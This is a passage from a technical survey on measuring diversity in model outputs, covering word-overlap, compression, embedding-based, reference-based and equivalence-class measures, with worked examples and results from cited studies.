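In a controlled experiment, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*) found that training can reduce both kinds of diversity. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite sides of a cultural value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The questions covered six values, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each value, for 12 runs per model. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept 1,536 for testing.

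The researchers measured the model's default with a neutral question. To measure steerability, they told the model to answer from one side, and counted a question only if the model could do this for both sides. They also tested recognition by asking the model which action matched a given side.

Under supervised fine-tuning, all three models soon chose the trained side on nearly every test question. Further training reduced steerability and recognition, which were near zero in the final Llama 3.1 versions. When the researchers then trained those versions to recognise both sides, both measures rose above 90% on the test questions, but the models still mostly chose the trained side by default. A model with a narrow default can therefore have either very low or very high steerability.

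The training was one-sided by design, so these figures do not describe ordinary alignment training. The default test also recorded only which action was more likely, so a model that gave one action a 51% probability would count the same as one that gave it 99%.

In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for image generators. They first give a plain prompt, such as one for a table in a living room, and check how evenly the pictures cover different materials. They then name a material in the prompt and check whether it appears. All four generators they tested favoured wooden tables by default, though some could draw glass ones on request. One generator also showed the opposite pattern, drawing birds with closed wings by default but struggling to do so on request.

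The default score ranged from 0.785 to 0.815 across the four generators, with higher scores meaning more even coverage. The guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly a picture follows its prompt, had a larger effect than the choice of generator. Raising it from 2 to 7.5 in one generator lowered the default score from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised the score for requested attributes from 0.261 to 0.315. Teotia and colleagues did not compare generators before and after alignment training.

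### What to report with a score

Readers can compare two diversity scores only if they know the following details for both:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Number, source, exact wording, how the researchers chose them, and any groups of related prompts |
| Models | Exact version, stage of training and date of sampling |
| Outputs | Number per prompt, number of repeated sets, and how many outputs were unusable |
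| Method | Separate requests or lists, and any instruction to vary the answers |
| Text settings | Temperature, top-k, top-p, length limit and thinking mode, including defaults that the provider fixes |
| Image settings | Guidance scale and how the researchers chose the starting noise |
| Format | Chat template, any standing instructions and the required answer format |
| Quality | The rule for excluding outputs and the number it removed |
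| Error | Standard error across prompts, and prompt-by-prompt differences when comparing models |

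## Measuring variation in wording and structure

The easiest way to compare the diversity of sets of outputs is to count how often their words repeat. A short program can do this for thousands of texts without anyone having to interpret them. However, most measures of this kind depend only on form, so they can rank two sets in the opposite order from a person judging how varied the content is.

### Distinct words

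An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The most common measure of repeated wording is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams,

counted over all the outputs in a set together. A score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced it for chat models that met almost any message with a stock reply. On film dialogue, four sentences such as "I don't know" made up 32% of the replies.

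Travel advice shows what the measure misses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, give the example of a request for a summer trip destination, where a base model may name several places and its aligned version often returns to one. Here are two invented sets of replies to a similar request:

| Three cities | Lisbon reworded |
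|---|---|
| Go to Lisbon in May | Visit Lisbon this spring |
| Go to Kyoto in May | Portugal's capital suits April |
| Go to Quito in May | Try Lisboa before summer |

The three-city set has 15 words, of which 7 are different (go, to, in, May and the names of the cities), so its distinct-1 is 7/15, or 0.47. The Lisbon set has 12 words and repeats none, so it scores 12/12, or 1.0. A traveller would get three suggestions from the three-city set and only one, reworded, from the Lisbon set, yet the Lisbon set scores more than twice as high. Distinct-2, which counts word pairs, ranks the sets in the same order, with 8/12 for the three cities and 9/9 for Lisbon.

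When Li and colleagues added a step to make candidate replies differ more from one another, the wording became more varied but the meaning did not, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

### Overlap between outputs

Distinct-n pools all the words in a set. Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed, compares each output with the others. It builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation. BLEU takes the share of a text's single words that also occur in a reference text, then the share of its word pairs, and so on up to a chosen length, usually four. It combines these shares by a geometric mean and lowers the score of texts shorter than the references. Self-BLEU treats every output in turn as the text and the rest as references:

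Self-BLEU = average over outputs i of BLEU(output i, all the other outputs).

A higher score means less diversity. In "Go to Lisbon in May", four of the five words also occur in the other two replies, as do two of the four word pairs ("go to" and "in May"). With a maximum length of two, BLEU is √(4/5 × 2/4) = 0.63, and the other two replies give the same figure. The Lisbon set scores 0, so it again looks more diverse. With a maximum length of four, both sets score 0, because no reply shares a run of three words with another and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. (Some programs smooth the zeros, which gives small positive scores instead.)

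The maximum length can also change which of two real models has the lower score. Zhu and colleagues tested several early text generators. At a maximum of two words, TextGAN had a slightly lower Self-BLEU than SeqGAN (0.942 against 0.950), but at a maximum of three words its score was much higher (0.931 against 0.840).

Set size also affects the score, because each extra output is another reference that can contain a match. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that using random subsets of equal size helps with this problem too.

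### Compression and sentence patterns

File compression offers a faster way to detect repetition. The program gzip replaces a string that occurred earlier in a file with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. To use it, a researcher joins all the outputs into one file and calculates

compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size.

A file that gzip shrinks from 1,000 bytes to 400 has a compression ratio of 2.5, and a higher ratio means more repetition. The formula comes from *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024). The paper also describes the inverse ratio, so readers should check which one is used before comparing figures. The travel sets are too short for this measure because gzip adds a fixed number of bytes to every file.

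Two texts can also share a sentence pattern without sharing words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) uses a program to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. It then collects every run of four to eight labels and keeps those that recur often across the texts, which it calls templates. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Researchers can also run gzip on the labels instead of the words.

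All three replies in the three-city set follow the pattern verb, preposition, name, preposition, name. The Lisbon replies have no run of four labels in common. The syntactic measure therefore agrees with the word counts:

| Measure | Three cities | Lisbon reworded | Set that looks more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.47 | 1.00 | Lisbon |
| Distinct-2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Lisbon |
| Self-BLEU, up to two words | 0.63 | 0 | Lisbon |
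| Self-BLEU, up to four words | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Replies with a shared four-label pattern | 100% | 0% | Lisbon |
| Different destinations | 3 | 1 | Three cities |

### Why longer texts look less diverse

Every extra word adds one to the total in distinct-1, but it adds to the number of different words only if it is new. Suppose a model draws each word at random from the same 1,000 equally likely words. The chance that C draws miss a particular word is 0.999^C, so the expected number of different words is 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^C). The model's choice of words never changes, but its score falls from 0.95 to 0.20 as the set grows:

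| Words in the set | Expected different words | Distinct-1 | Adjusted, V = 1,000 | Adjusted, V = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The last two columns show a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replace the total number of words with the number of different words that a random draw would produce:

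EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]),

where N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. In their comparison of dialogue systems, two systems tied on distinct-1 with 2.35%. EAD gave the one with longer replies 5.23% and the other 4.80%. EAD also agreed somewhat better with crowdworkers' ratings of diversity.

EAD is independent of length only under certain conditions, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it length-independent. The EAD formula assumes that all words are equally likely, which is never true of real language. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed stable on film subtitles but fell with length on Twitter posts, and they advise checking its behaviour on the training data first.

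The correction also depends on V, as the table shows. It is exact when V is 1,000 because the invented model uses exactly 1,000 words. When V is 100,000, it barely changes the score, because so few draws from such a large vocabulary would rarely repeat a word. Liu and colleagues scored sets of 2,000 sentences with a V of 30,522, and for those sets the correction is substantial. Karouzos and colleagues take V from the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and average the score over n-grams of one to five tokens. With a vocabulary as large as the tokenizer's, a set of ten short answers would get nearly the same score from EAD as from plain distinct-n.

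### Training on a biased measure

Length bias can do more damage when developers use a measure to choose training data. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, found that common measures of varied wording favour short texts, as did the reward model they used to judge quality. They then applied Diverse Preference Optimization, the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, which trains a model to prefer unusual, high-quality answers to common, low-quality ones. In the 3,000 pairs of stories it selected, the preferred story was on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected one. After training, the average length of stories by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 123 words to 111, and of those by Olmo 2 7B from 74 to 62.

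Deshpande and colleagues instead kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. Models trained on these pairs wrote longer stories than before (139 words for Llama and 84 for Olmo), so matching the pairs by length removed the push towards shorter stories but did not hold story length constant.

Diversity Decile is a proposed score for how varied the wording of a story is. It is based on 800,000 stories, grouped by word count and divided within each group into ten bands according to a measure of varied wording. A new story receives the band, from 0 to 9, that it reaches among stories of its own length, so long and short stories can be compared. However, the score only measures the vocabulary inside one story. A model that wrote the same richly worded story every time would score well, so Diversity Decile cannot replace a comparison between outputs.

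### Which scores to report

Many of these scores carry much the same information. Shaib and colleagues had six aligned models summarise 500 articles from each of two news collections, then calculated the correlations between scores. Each summary had a different source article, so they were measuring across-prompt diversity. The compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with the other scores based on n-grams, including those that divide the number of distinct words by the total number of words, but only weakly with Self-BLEU.

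"Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity" recommends reporting four scores: the compression ratio of the words, the compression ratio of the part-of-speech labels, Self-BLEU and self-repetition. To calculate self-repetition, one takes each run of four words in a text and counts how many other texts contain it. One then adds up these counts, adds 1 to the total and takes the logarithm. The score is the average of this value over all the texts. The part-of-speech ratio showed models' summaries to be less varied than journalists' writing in more cases than any other score did.

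Low correlation alone doesn't make a score informative. Self-BLEU was 0.003 or less for seven of the nine sources of text in one collection, so it mostly distinguished two models from the other sources. The study also compared the scores only with one another and with standard measures of summary quality, not with people's judgments of diversity.

Shaib and colleagues argue that text length should be reported beside every score. In one collection, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest compression ratio, 2.72 against 2.54 for Llama 2. When the researchers cut all summaries of an article to the length of the shortest, Llama 2 became the most repetitive, with a ratio of 2.96 against 2.39 for StableLM. However, cutting hides repetition near the ends of long texts, and adding a model with shorter outputs means recalculating every score.

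### Surprise at each further output

A language model can detect patterns that word counts miss. If someone has read nine stories about lighthouse keepers, the tenth is easier to predict. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, turn this idea into a measure called Decan. It uses a base model as the scorer, which need not be the model that wrote the outputs. The scorer's surprise at a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token, so a token with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits of surprise. The calculation has five steps:

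1. Put the prompt and all n outputs into one text, in random order.
2. Run the scorer over this text, add up its surprise at the tokens of each output, and divide by the output's length in bytes.
3. Repeat with other random orders and average the results by position. The average for the last position, aₙ, is the surprise that remains after the scorer has seen the other n − 1 outputs.
4. Score each output alone after the prompt. If h is the average surprise per byte, the coherence is C = 2^(−h).
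5. Multiply the two: Decan = C × aₙ.

Suppose the outputs average 1 bit per byte when each is measured alone, so that C is 0.5. If the other outputs don't help with prediction, aₙ is also 1 and the score is 0.5. If they are paraphrases and aₙ drops to 0.2, the score is 0.1. Random characters stay unpredictable, at perhaps 7 bits per byte, but their C is only 2⁻⁷, so the score is about 0.05.

Khoriaty and colleagues first tried the measure on artificial sets of ten texts, using two different scorers:

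| Set | GPT-2 as scorer | Qwen2.5-3B as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Several kinds of coherent text | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Several kinds of text with scrambled words | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Coherent and incoherent texts together | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Both scorers gave varied coherent texts higher scores than paraphrases, as intended. But the mixture of sense and nonsense scored highest with both, and Qwen2.5-3B also scored scrambled texts higher than coherent ones. A high score can therefore mean that some outputs are broken, so a separate quality check is necessary.

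In a further test, aₙ rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of kinds of text in a set from one to ten. It also distinguished more varied from less varied sets of human writing, though less accurately than a measure based on embeddings. Over the stages of Olmo 2's alignment training, aₙ fell. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on the human writing, so that test may overstate its accuracy, but they had fixed the formula before they scored the Olmo 2 outputs.

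Decan cannot fully separate varied outputs from unusual ones. When the other outputs don't help predict an output, aₙ equals h, the surprise of a typical output alone, and the score becomes h × 2^(−h). This score rises from 0.46 at 0.8 bits per byte to a peak of 0.53 at about 1.44, so unrelated odd stories can score higher than unrelated plain ones. The problem appeared in the human writing, where the ending "He scored winner" came from a set of paraphrases but had a surprise of 1.78 bits per byte.

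The score also does not show whether form or content varied. The artificial sets included haiku, recipes and computer code, which differ in both. Scores can be compared only if they come from the same scorer and the same number of outputs, because a scorer that sees more examples predicts the next one better. Length also affects the score, because the scorer predicts the later parts of a long text more easily. For Olmo 2, the researchers therefore cut all the responses to a prompt to the same length and dropped the 111 of 300 prompts for which this would have left less than 50 bytes.

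### When wording is what matters

Word-based measures are suitable when the complaint is about repeated wording itself, such as the same opening in every story or the same sentence pattern in a hundred product descriptions. A list of the repeated phrases is often more useful than a score because it shows what to change. Deshpande and colleagues looked for repeated patterns in 20,000 generated stories and found a preposition followed by an article or similar word, as in "In the" or "As a", in 15,782 of them, often at the start. They then asked the models to rewrite each story without a standard opening, and the vocabulary within the stories became somewhat more varied.

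*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compares two collections of generated children's stories in the same way. "Once upon a time" appears in 59% of the stories in the older collection, TinyStories. The most common four-word phrase in the newer one, SimpleStories, is "took a deep breath", which appears in 7%. The template rates are much closer, at 100% for TinyStories and 88.9% for SimpleStories, because a story counts if it contains just one of the hundred most common six-label patterns, and nearly every story does. The number of templates per token distinguishes the collections more clearly, at 0.026 for TinyStories and 0.016 for SimpleStories.

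## Measuring distances between embeddings

"Visit Lisbon this spring" and "Try Lisboa before summer" share no words, but an encoder trained to recognise similar meanings should place them close together. A score based on embeddings can therefore reflect that both replies recommend the same city. The score depends on the choice of encoder and on the formula that combines the distances into one number.

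### Mean pairwise distance

An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity, and mean pairwise distance is its average over all pairs in the set:

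mean pairwise distance = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of outputs i and j, and the sum runs over the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

In one invented set of three stories, two are identical and the third has an embedding orthogonal to theirs, so the pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1. In a second invented set of three, every pair has a similarity of 1/3, so all three distances are 2/3. The mean distance is 0.67 for both sets, but the first contains only two different stories, while the second contains three that have something in common.

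### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that separates these sets. It extends the effective number to items that are partly alike. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the similarities in a table with n rows and n columns, the similarity matrix K. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers usually changes the proportions of the list. For certain lists, it only multiplies the whole list by a constant, and that constant is an eigenvalue.
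4. Treat the n eigenvalues as shares, calculate their entropy and take the exponential.

With cosine similarity, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so step 4 works as it does for the shares of red and green apples.

For the first set, the rows of K are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying K/3 by the list (1, 1, 0) gives (2/3, 2/3, 0), so 2/3 is an eigenvalue. The lists (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) give the other two eigenvalues, 1/3 and 0. For the second set, (1, 1, 1) gives the eigenvalue 5/9, and (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) each give 2/9.

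| | Two identical, one orthogonal | Every pair 1/3 similar |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of K/3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 |
| Entropy | 0.637 | 0.995 |
| Vendi Score | 1.89 | 2.70 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the first set, the eigenvalues are the shares of the two kinds of story, so the score is the effective number for a two-to-one split. Three completely different stories would score 3, but those in the second set are partly similar, so their score is 2.70.

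A related formula shows more directly why the sets differ. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that weight rare kinds differently. The order-2 score is 1 divided by the average squared similarity, counting each item's similarity to itself. Squaring leaves a similarity of 1 unchanged but reduces 1/3 to 1/9, so one exact duplicate lowers the score more than three mild resemblances do. The set with the duplicate scores 1.80, and the other scores 2.45.

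Duplicates can hide in real data in the same way. Friedman and Dieng compared generators of molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. Average distance ranked one of them among the most diverse, while the Vendi Score ranked it last. Its molecules were dissimilar on average, but they included clusters of exact or near copies. (The average in that comparison includes each item's zero distance to itself, which makes it slightly lower than mean pairwise distance.)

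Mean pairwise distance also becomes less sensitive as the number of kinds grows. In a large set with k equally common and completely different kinds, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/k. Going from 2 kinds to 4 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99, while the Vendi Score doubles in both cases.

The Vendi Score also has weaknesses. It can't exceed the number of outputs, and it tends to rise with set size, unlike mean pairwise distance. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise can get a high Vendi Score, just as it can get a high mean pairwise distance, and advise measuring quality separately. The score's mathematical properties don't guarantee that it agrees with human raters.

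### A test of 21 measures

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures on a benchmark called EmbDivBench. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which one of Stirling's three properties increased while the other two stayed fixed. Half of the test used Wikipedia sentences. For these, they used the article's topic as a stand-in for the sentence's meaning and grouped the topics into broader domains, such as the humanities.

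| Property | What changed over the five levels | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics | Even split, 10 domains |
| Balance | From one topic with half of the sentences to an even split | 50 topics, 10 domains |
| Disparity | Topics drawn from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 domains | 50 topics, even split |

The other half used simulated embeddings, clusters of random points with the same structure. The researchers built each sequence five times with different random choices. They scored how well each measure ordered each sequence's five datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. Swapping two neighbouring datasets lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

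On the simulated data, six measures, including mean pairwise distance, had correlations of at least 0.9 for all three properties. No measure did so on Wikipedia text. Averaged over the three properties, Graph Entropy had the highest correlation there (0.88). Two less familiar measures, Cluster Inertia (0.85) and Chamfer Distance (0.82), also did well, and the Vendi Score reached 0.77. The correlation for mean pairwise distance fell to roughly half its simulated value. Disparity was the hardest property to detect, and no measure responded to one property alone.

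Some of the errors may come from the data. One of the researchers read 750 of the sentences and found that 17.9% had no sign of their assigned topic. This share was similar across levels, so it probably made every measure look worse without favouring a particular order.

Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance. They recommend Graph Entropy for general use, followed by the Vendi Score. They suggest Chamfer Distance or MST Dispersion for measuring variety alone, and MST Dispersion for disparity. Chamfer Distance is the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, and MST Dispersion is the smallest total length of links needed to join all the items.

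This advice may not apply to ten responses to one prompt. EmbDivBench consists of single sentences on many subjects, and it has no small sets or human ratings. Cluster Inertia, as tested, sorts the items into 200 clusters, which is impossible with ten items. Graph Entropy has a more serious problem, because halving every distance leaves its score unchanged. For each item, it divides the distances to all the other items by their total and calculates the entropy of these shares. The score is the sum of these entropies, so it depends only on the shares.

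Adding a third invented set, of near-paraphrases in which every pair has a similarity of 0.99, shows the effect:

| Measure | Two identical, one orthogonal | Every pair 1/3 similar | Every pair 0.99 similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Vendi Score | 1.89 | 2.70 | 1.05 |
| Chamfer Distance | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| MST Dispersion | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| Graph Entropy | 0.69 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

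Graph Entropy gives the three near-paraphrases the highest possible score for three items, so a model that answers every request with ten slight rewordings of one reply could look as diverse as one that gives ten unrelated replies.

A smaller version of this problem appears in real text. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) present a software tool for these measures and try it on 1,000 lines of news. When they replaced some of the news with scientific abstracts, the Vendi Score rose from 90 to 138 and mean pairwise distance rose from 0.81 to 0.92, but Graph Entropy fell slightly, from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5.

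For a handful of responses, the Vendi Score at a fixed set size therefore looks safer than Graph Entropy, though EmbDivBench tested neither measure on sets that small.

### What the encoder counts as different

A distance formula cannot recover a difference that the encoder leaves out. The emb-diversity paper shows this with about 800 essays by people and 800 by language models, written on the same topics. The researchers embedded the essays twice, with one encoder trained to represent meaning and another to represent writing style.

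| Measure | Encoder | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Mean pairwise distance | Style | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Vendi Score | Meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Vendi Score | Style | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The second encoder shows much less variation in the models' style, but mean pairwise distance under the first encoder alone makes the two collections look equally diverse. The similar scores for meaning may owe a lot to the shared essay topics. Pooling essays on different topics mixes diversity within prompts with diversity across prompts, so models could repeat the same argument on each topic without lowering the score much.

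Results can also differ between encoders built for the same purpose. Su and colleagues ran the Wikipedia half of EmbDivBench with three semantic encoders, MiniLM, Qwen3 and E5. With MiniLM, mean pairwise distance tracked neither variety nor balance well. Qwen3's embeddings made it fairly good at both, while E5's made it very good at detecting balance but poor at detecting variety. Graph Entropy's correlation for disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM but 0.50 with Qwen3. Some broad findings held for all three encoders, including that disparity was hard to measure. With a style encoder, the measures could not track differences in topic, as expected.

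Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, found more agreement. They studied methods in which several copies of a model revise their answers after reading one another's, and a judge then picks one. The researchers compared six ways of generating scientific ideas with the model Qwen3-8B and calculated the Vendi Score for sets of five outputs, using five encoders. The rankings from the other four encoders had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from MiniLM. Three of the six methods were:

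| Encoder | Single model | Standard debate | Debate designed for diversity | Rank correlation with MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2.54 | 2.47 | 3.04 | – |
| Jina v3 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 2.65 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 | 2.33 | 2.36 | 2.76 | 0.83 |
| BGE | 1.66 | 1.63 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma | 1.91 | 1.89 | 2.36 | 0.94 |

The same method ranked first with all five encoders, by a clear margin. Smaller differences were less consistent across encoders. The paper's main question was whether debate reduces diversity, and standard debate scored as less diverse than a single model with four encoders but slightly more diverse with Qwen3. The scores also varied widely. The same outputs can have a Vendi Score of 2.5 with MiniLM and 1.7 with BGE, so the "effective number of ideas" should not be taken literally without naming the encoder.

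EmbDivBench tested whether scores followed a known order, whereas the debate study tested whether encoders agreed with one another on one measure and one task. Encoders can agree because they miss the same differences. None of the five encoders was built to represent style, for example, so their agreement is weak evidence about differences in style.

Most encoders cut off text beyond a maximum length, so two long stories that differ only in their endings may receive identical embeddings. The emb-diversity tool can avoid this by embedding a text in pieces and combining the results.

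Su and colleagues recommend checking that an encoder responds to the kind of difference the researcher wants to measure. For the stories about a boy and his dog, a researcher could write pairs that differ only in plot, only in names or only in wording. If changing "Joe" to "Sam" moves the embedding further than changing the plot does, the encoder is unsuitable for a teacher who wants different plots.

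### Comparing outputs with reference data

The measures so far use only the generator's outputs, but others compare those outputs with a reference collection, such as real photographs or human writing. Fréchet distance summarises each collection by the mean and covariance of its embeddings, then measures how far apart the two summaries are. The covariance describes how the embeddings spread in every direction. The best-known version, Fréchet Inception distance, uses embeddings from the Inception image classifier, and researchers have applied the same calculation to text.

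If embeddings had only one dimension, the usual squared form would be

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

Three invented generators can then get the same score for different reasons:

| Collection | Mean | Standard deviation | Squared Fréchet distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Too narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right spread, wrong content | 1 | 2 | 1 |
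| Too varied | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Fréchet distance measures diversity and quality together, so a poor score doesn't show which one is the problem. The outputs could be too similar, too varied or unlike the reference.

Precision and recall measure quality and diversity separately. In a common version, precision is the share of generated items that lie close to some real item, and recall is the share of real items that lie close to some generated item. A generator that produces the same excellent picture of a cat every time would have high precision and low recall.

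However, recall doesn't reflect how often the generator produces each kind of item. Friedman and Dieng compared three generators trained on photographs of cats. The generator with the highest recall (0.52) had the lowest Vendi Score (13.1, compared with 13.6 and 14.9 for the other two). A real photograph counts as covered if even one generated image is a good match for it, so this generator could have covered many photographs while much of its output was near-duplicates.

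Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, developed a version for text that does take proportions into account. It treats the comparison as a problem of moving the outputs onto the reference at the lowest cost, where the cost is the distance moved. For fidelity, each output may go to its nearest reference text. For diversity, the outputs must also end up spread over the reference texts in the right proportions, and the score depends on the extra cost of doing so. With κ as the average distance between two random draws from the reference,

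fidelity = exp(−nearest cost / κ) and diversity = exp(−extra cost / κ).

Suppose the reference is split evenly between two topics at a distance of 1, so that κ is 0.5. If every output matches the first topic exactly, the nearest cost is 0 and fidelity is 1. Half of the outputs must then move a distance of 1 to restore the even split, so the extra cost is 0.5 and diversity is exp(−1), or 0.37. If the outputs were instead split evenly but each lay 0.5 from its own topic, fidelity would be 0.37 and diversity would be 1.

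Wang and colleagues tested the scores on scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. They added topics one at a time, up to the ten in the reference. Diversity rose in all ten collections they tried, while fidelity showed a significant trend in only two.

Their second experiment shows how much the choice of reference matters. Language models wrote new school mathematics problems based on between 0.1% and 10% of an existing collection. The original human-written problems would have made a poor reference because people and models write in different styles, which would have affected the scores. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite every original problem and used the rewritten collection as the reference. Across seven datasets, the diversity score correlated at 0.97 with the accuracy of a small model trained on the data. This supports the score as a guide to training data, but the study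 did not compare models before and after alignment training.

### Coverage of human writing

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, applied the idea of recall to human writing. They took human responses to three tasks: suggesting a use for a rope, listing ten unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They split each collection at random into a reference half and a comparison half, and drew the same number of outputs from a model (500 for the word lists and 2,000 for each of the other tasks).

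A reference response counts as covered if at least one model output lies within a fixed radius of it. To set the radius, the researchers found the distance from each reference response to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference half and took the median. They also calculated the share of model outputs that lie within this radius of a human response. The comparison half shows how an equally large group of people would score.

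The researchers tested five open models that had gone through alignment training, at two temperatures. The averages were:

| | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses covered, temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Human responses covered, temperature 1 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Human responses covered by other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Model outputs near a human response, temperature 1 | 92% | 97% | 96% |
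| Other people's responses near a human response | 90% | 93% | 90% |

Most of what the models wrote resembled something a person had written, but it covered a much smaller part of what people wrote. The gap was largest for unusual responses. Yang and colleagues also pooled the outputs of all five models at both temperatures. This gave them ten times as many responses as the human comparison half contained, but coverage was still below the human level on every task.

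The last two rows show why higher precision doesn't necessarily mean higher quality. The models scored higher than other people did because about one human response in ten was too unusual to lie near any response in the reference half. A model can raise its precision by giving more typical responses, and original writing would lower the score.

The size of the gap depends on the radius. For rope uses, the models' average coverage was 40% of the human level with the main radius, 21% with a smaller one, and 76% with the largest one tested. The models stayed below the human level on average at every radius and with two other encoders, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any one percentage.

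Closeness in the embedding space also means different things for different tasks. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of neighbouring responses. For rope uses, they judged 77% of the covered human responses clearly similar to the nearest model output, compared with 23% of the uncovered ones. For fan fiction, they judged the events clearly similar in only 32% of covered pairs, compared with 11% of uncovered ones. A "covered" story may therefore have a quite different plot from anything the model wrote.

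The fan fiction results also depend on the source of the human reference texts. These were pieces of 200 to 250 words from an online archive, while the models wrote complete stories of that length on request. The human passages that one model's stories did not cover contained more sentence fragments and less dialogue. This could reflect a limit of the model or the difference between the two writing tasks. Yang and colleagues did not test base models, so they could not tell whether alignment training caused the gap.

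Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the rank correlation between coverage and mean pairwise distance ranged from 0.35 to 0.89, depending on the task and encoder. Models with more spread-out outputs tended to cover more human writing, but the correlation was weak for fan fiction with the main encoder.

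## Counting different meanings of acceptable quality

Embedding distance measures how much outputs differ, but a teacher with ten stories may want to know how many different ones there are. A researcher can answer this by sorting the outputs into equivalence classes, groups whose members all count as the same, and counting the classes. The count measures only variety, while entropy over the classes also reflects how evenly the outputs are spread among them.

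A trained classifier or a language-model judge can sort the outputs into classes, and for programs, running the code can also do this. Sorting does not measure quality, since ten different nonsensical outputs could form ten classes. Several measures therefore combine the classes with a quality score.

### NoveltyBench

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NOVELTYBENCH*, a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that should each have many good answers. They wrote 100 themselves, covering random choices, factual questions with several right answers, creative writing and opinions. GPT-4o selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, and its choices agreed with human labels on 85% of a sample of 100.

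Eight of the researchers also answered each of the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o gave the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sample answers. The eight worked or studied at the same institution, so their answers probably vary less than the public's would. Even so, their answers varied more than separate draws from most of the models. Three leading models roughly matched the human level only when they were given their earlier answers and told to give a different one.

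The benchmark groups functionally equivalent outputs together. It treats two stories with the same plot but different names as equivalent. Because it ignores names, its score would not reflect the repetition if ten stories with different plots were all about Joe and Fido.

To apply the rule automatically, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs. They used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and kept 100 for testing. A program then goes through a model's outputs in order:

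1. The first output starts a class.
2. The program compares each later output with one randomly chosen member of every existing class.
3. The output joins the first class for which the classifier finds a match. If there is no match, it starts a new class.

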